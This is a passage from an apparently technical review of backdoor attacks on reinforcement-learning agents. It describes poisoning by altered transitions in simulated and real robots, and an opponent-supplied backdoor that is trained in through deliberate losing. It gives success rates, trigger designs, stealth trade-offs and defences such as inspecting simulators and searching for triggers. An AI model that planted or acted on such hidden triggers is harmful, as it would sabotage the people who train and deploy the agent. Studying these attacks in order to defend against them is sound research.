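Taken literally, the assumption fails in many tasks. In Breakout, for example, a random move may be as good as any other while the ball is moving up. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the result still holds as long as the agent might later reach a state where random actions hurt it, and their attack succeeded in 97.6 percent of triggered states in Breakout. More importantly, the guarantee applies only to optimal policies, whereas real training produces approximate ones.

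In three simulated robot tasks, the attack's success rate was between 92 and 99 percent. *TrojDRL* and *SleeperNets* reached at most 66 percent, but Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both to continuous actions themselves. Stealth was good but not perfect. In a task where a robot carries a ball to a table, the backdoored agent's average return without the trigger was 393, compared with 441 for a clean agent.

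The agents were also tested on real robots, with a plus-shaped piece of foam as the trigger. One robot normally waited for another to cross an intersection, but drove into it when the foam was in view. The evidence is videos and velocity measurements rather than a success rate, so it shows that such a backdoor can still work when moved from simulation to hardware, but not how reliably.

The poisoning rate understates how much this attack tampers with training. In the intersection task, the trigger appeared in 1 percent of training steps, but the agent had lost control in another 2.3 percent. More poisoning did not always help the attacker. On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, doubling the poisoning rate from 1 to 2 percent lowered the attack's success rate from 92 to 86 percent.

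This attack poses a problem for defenders who look for triggers in the simulator the agent trained in, because they are searching $M'$ instead of $M$. When the simulator itself shows the trigger, the target action has no bad consequences, so the return does not expose the backdoor. The defender should therefore use a simulator from a different source. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators because users can inspect the code, although they warn that inspection can miss problems.

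### An opponent that rewards the backdoor

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker even less access. The victim trains an agent against an opponent someone else supplied, and the opponent influences the training only through legal moves in the game. The paper models this as a Markov game with separate reward functions for the attacker and the victim.

The trigger is a sequence of opponent actions, after which the victim is meant to carry out a fixed sequence of its own actions and then return to normal play. If the victim responds as intended during training, the opponent starts losing on purpose, so the victim receives more reward and learns to repeat the response.

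This is why the separate rewards matter. During training, the attacker gives up its own reward to increase the victim's, so a model that scores the adversary by the negated reward would get this phase backwards. After training, the attacker's goal changes. A new opponent decides when to use the trigger by solving

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t R^{\text{att}}_t\Bigr] - p\,N,$$

where $N$ is the number of times it starts the trigger and $p$ is a penalty for each use. The penalty represents the risk that somebody will notice, which has no counterpart in Chen and colleagues' detection objective.

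Liu and colleagues tested the attack in Pong, Boxing and Surround, a game in which each player tries to trap the other. The opponent triggered the backdoor by doing nothing for four steps, and it started this sequence with a probability of 3 percent during training. They summarise the results as a success rate of over 90 percent and a fall of over 80 percent in the victim's return, but only one of the twelve agents in the main comparison exceeded 90 percent success, and the lowest rate was 31.4 percent. In the best case, a Boxing agent's return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30 percent of its time on the trigger, but only to 75.1 when it spent 5 percent.

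Agents with an LSTM were more vulnerable than those without one in all six comparisons. Both kinds received the ten latest frames, so even the agents without an LSTM could see the whole trigger. Liu and colleagues suggest that an LSTM is better at connecting the response with later rewards.

Success and stealth conflicted for one type of Pong agent. Raising the trigger probability during training from 1 to 5 percent increased the success rate from 33.4 to 55.4 percent, but lowered the score against a normal opponent from 18.8 to 12.2. A clean agent scored 18.9. The theorems about malicious MDPs show that an optimal policy can satisfy both objectives, but they do not apply to this attack, and even if they did, a trained agent may be far from optimal.

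Further training against normal opponents did not remove the backdoor. After 128,000 additional steps, one agent's success rate had fallen only from 83.2 to 69.5 percent. Searching the two-agent game for the trigger may be more promising, because Surround has five actions and a defender could try all 625 possible four-step triggers.

### What each formulation represents

| Formulation | Deployment | Training | Stealth | Attacker's goal | Trigger memory |
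|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent game | Adversary acts against a frozen agent | Not included | Not included | Lowest return for the Trojan agent | Assumed to be part of the state |
| Constrained Markov game | Attacker switches between versions of the dynamics | Attacker designs policy and trigger together | Near-optimal return without the trigger, small changes to the dynamics | Any reward based on the victim's states and actions | Attacker remembers recent observations, policy has no memory |
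| Malicious MDP, altered rewards | Only the response to the trigger | Triggered states at a set poisoning rate | Return close to a clean agent's | A chosen action | None, trigger is visible in the current state |
| Malicious MDP, altered transitions | Only the response to the trigger | Triggered states at a set poisoning rate, loss of control as a penalty | Return close to a clean agent's | A chosen action | None, trigger is visible in the current state |
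| Supply-chain game | Opponent decides when to use the trigger | Opponent influences the victim through legal moves | Penalty for each use of the trigger | A chosen series of victim actions, then the attacker's own return | Policy depends on the time since the trigger |
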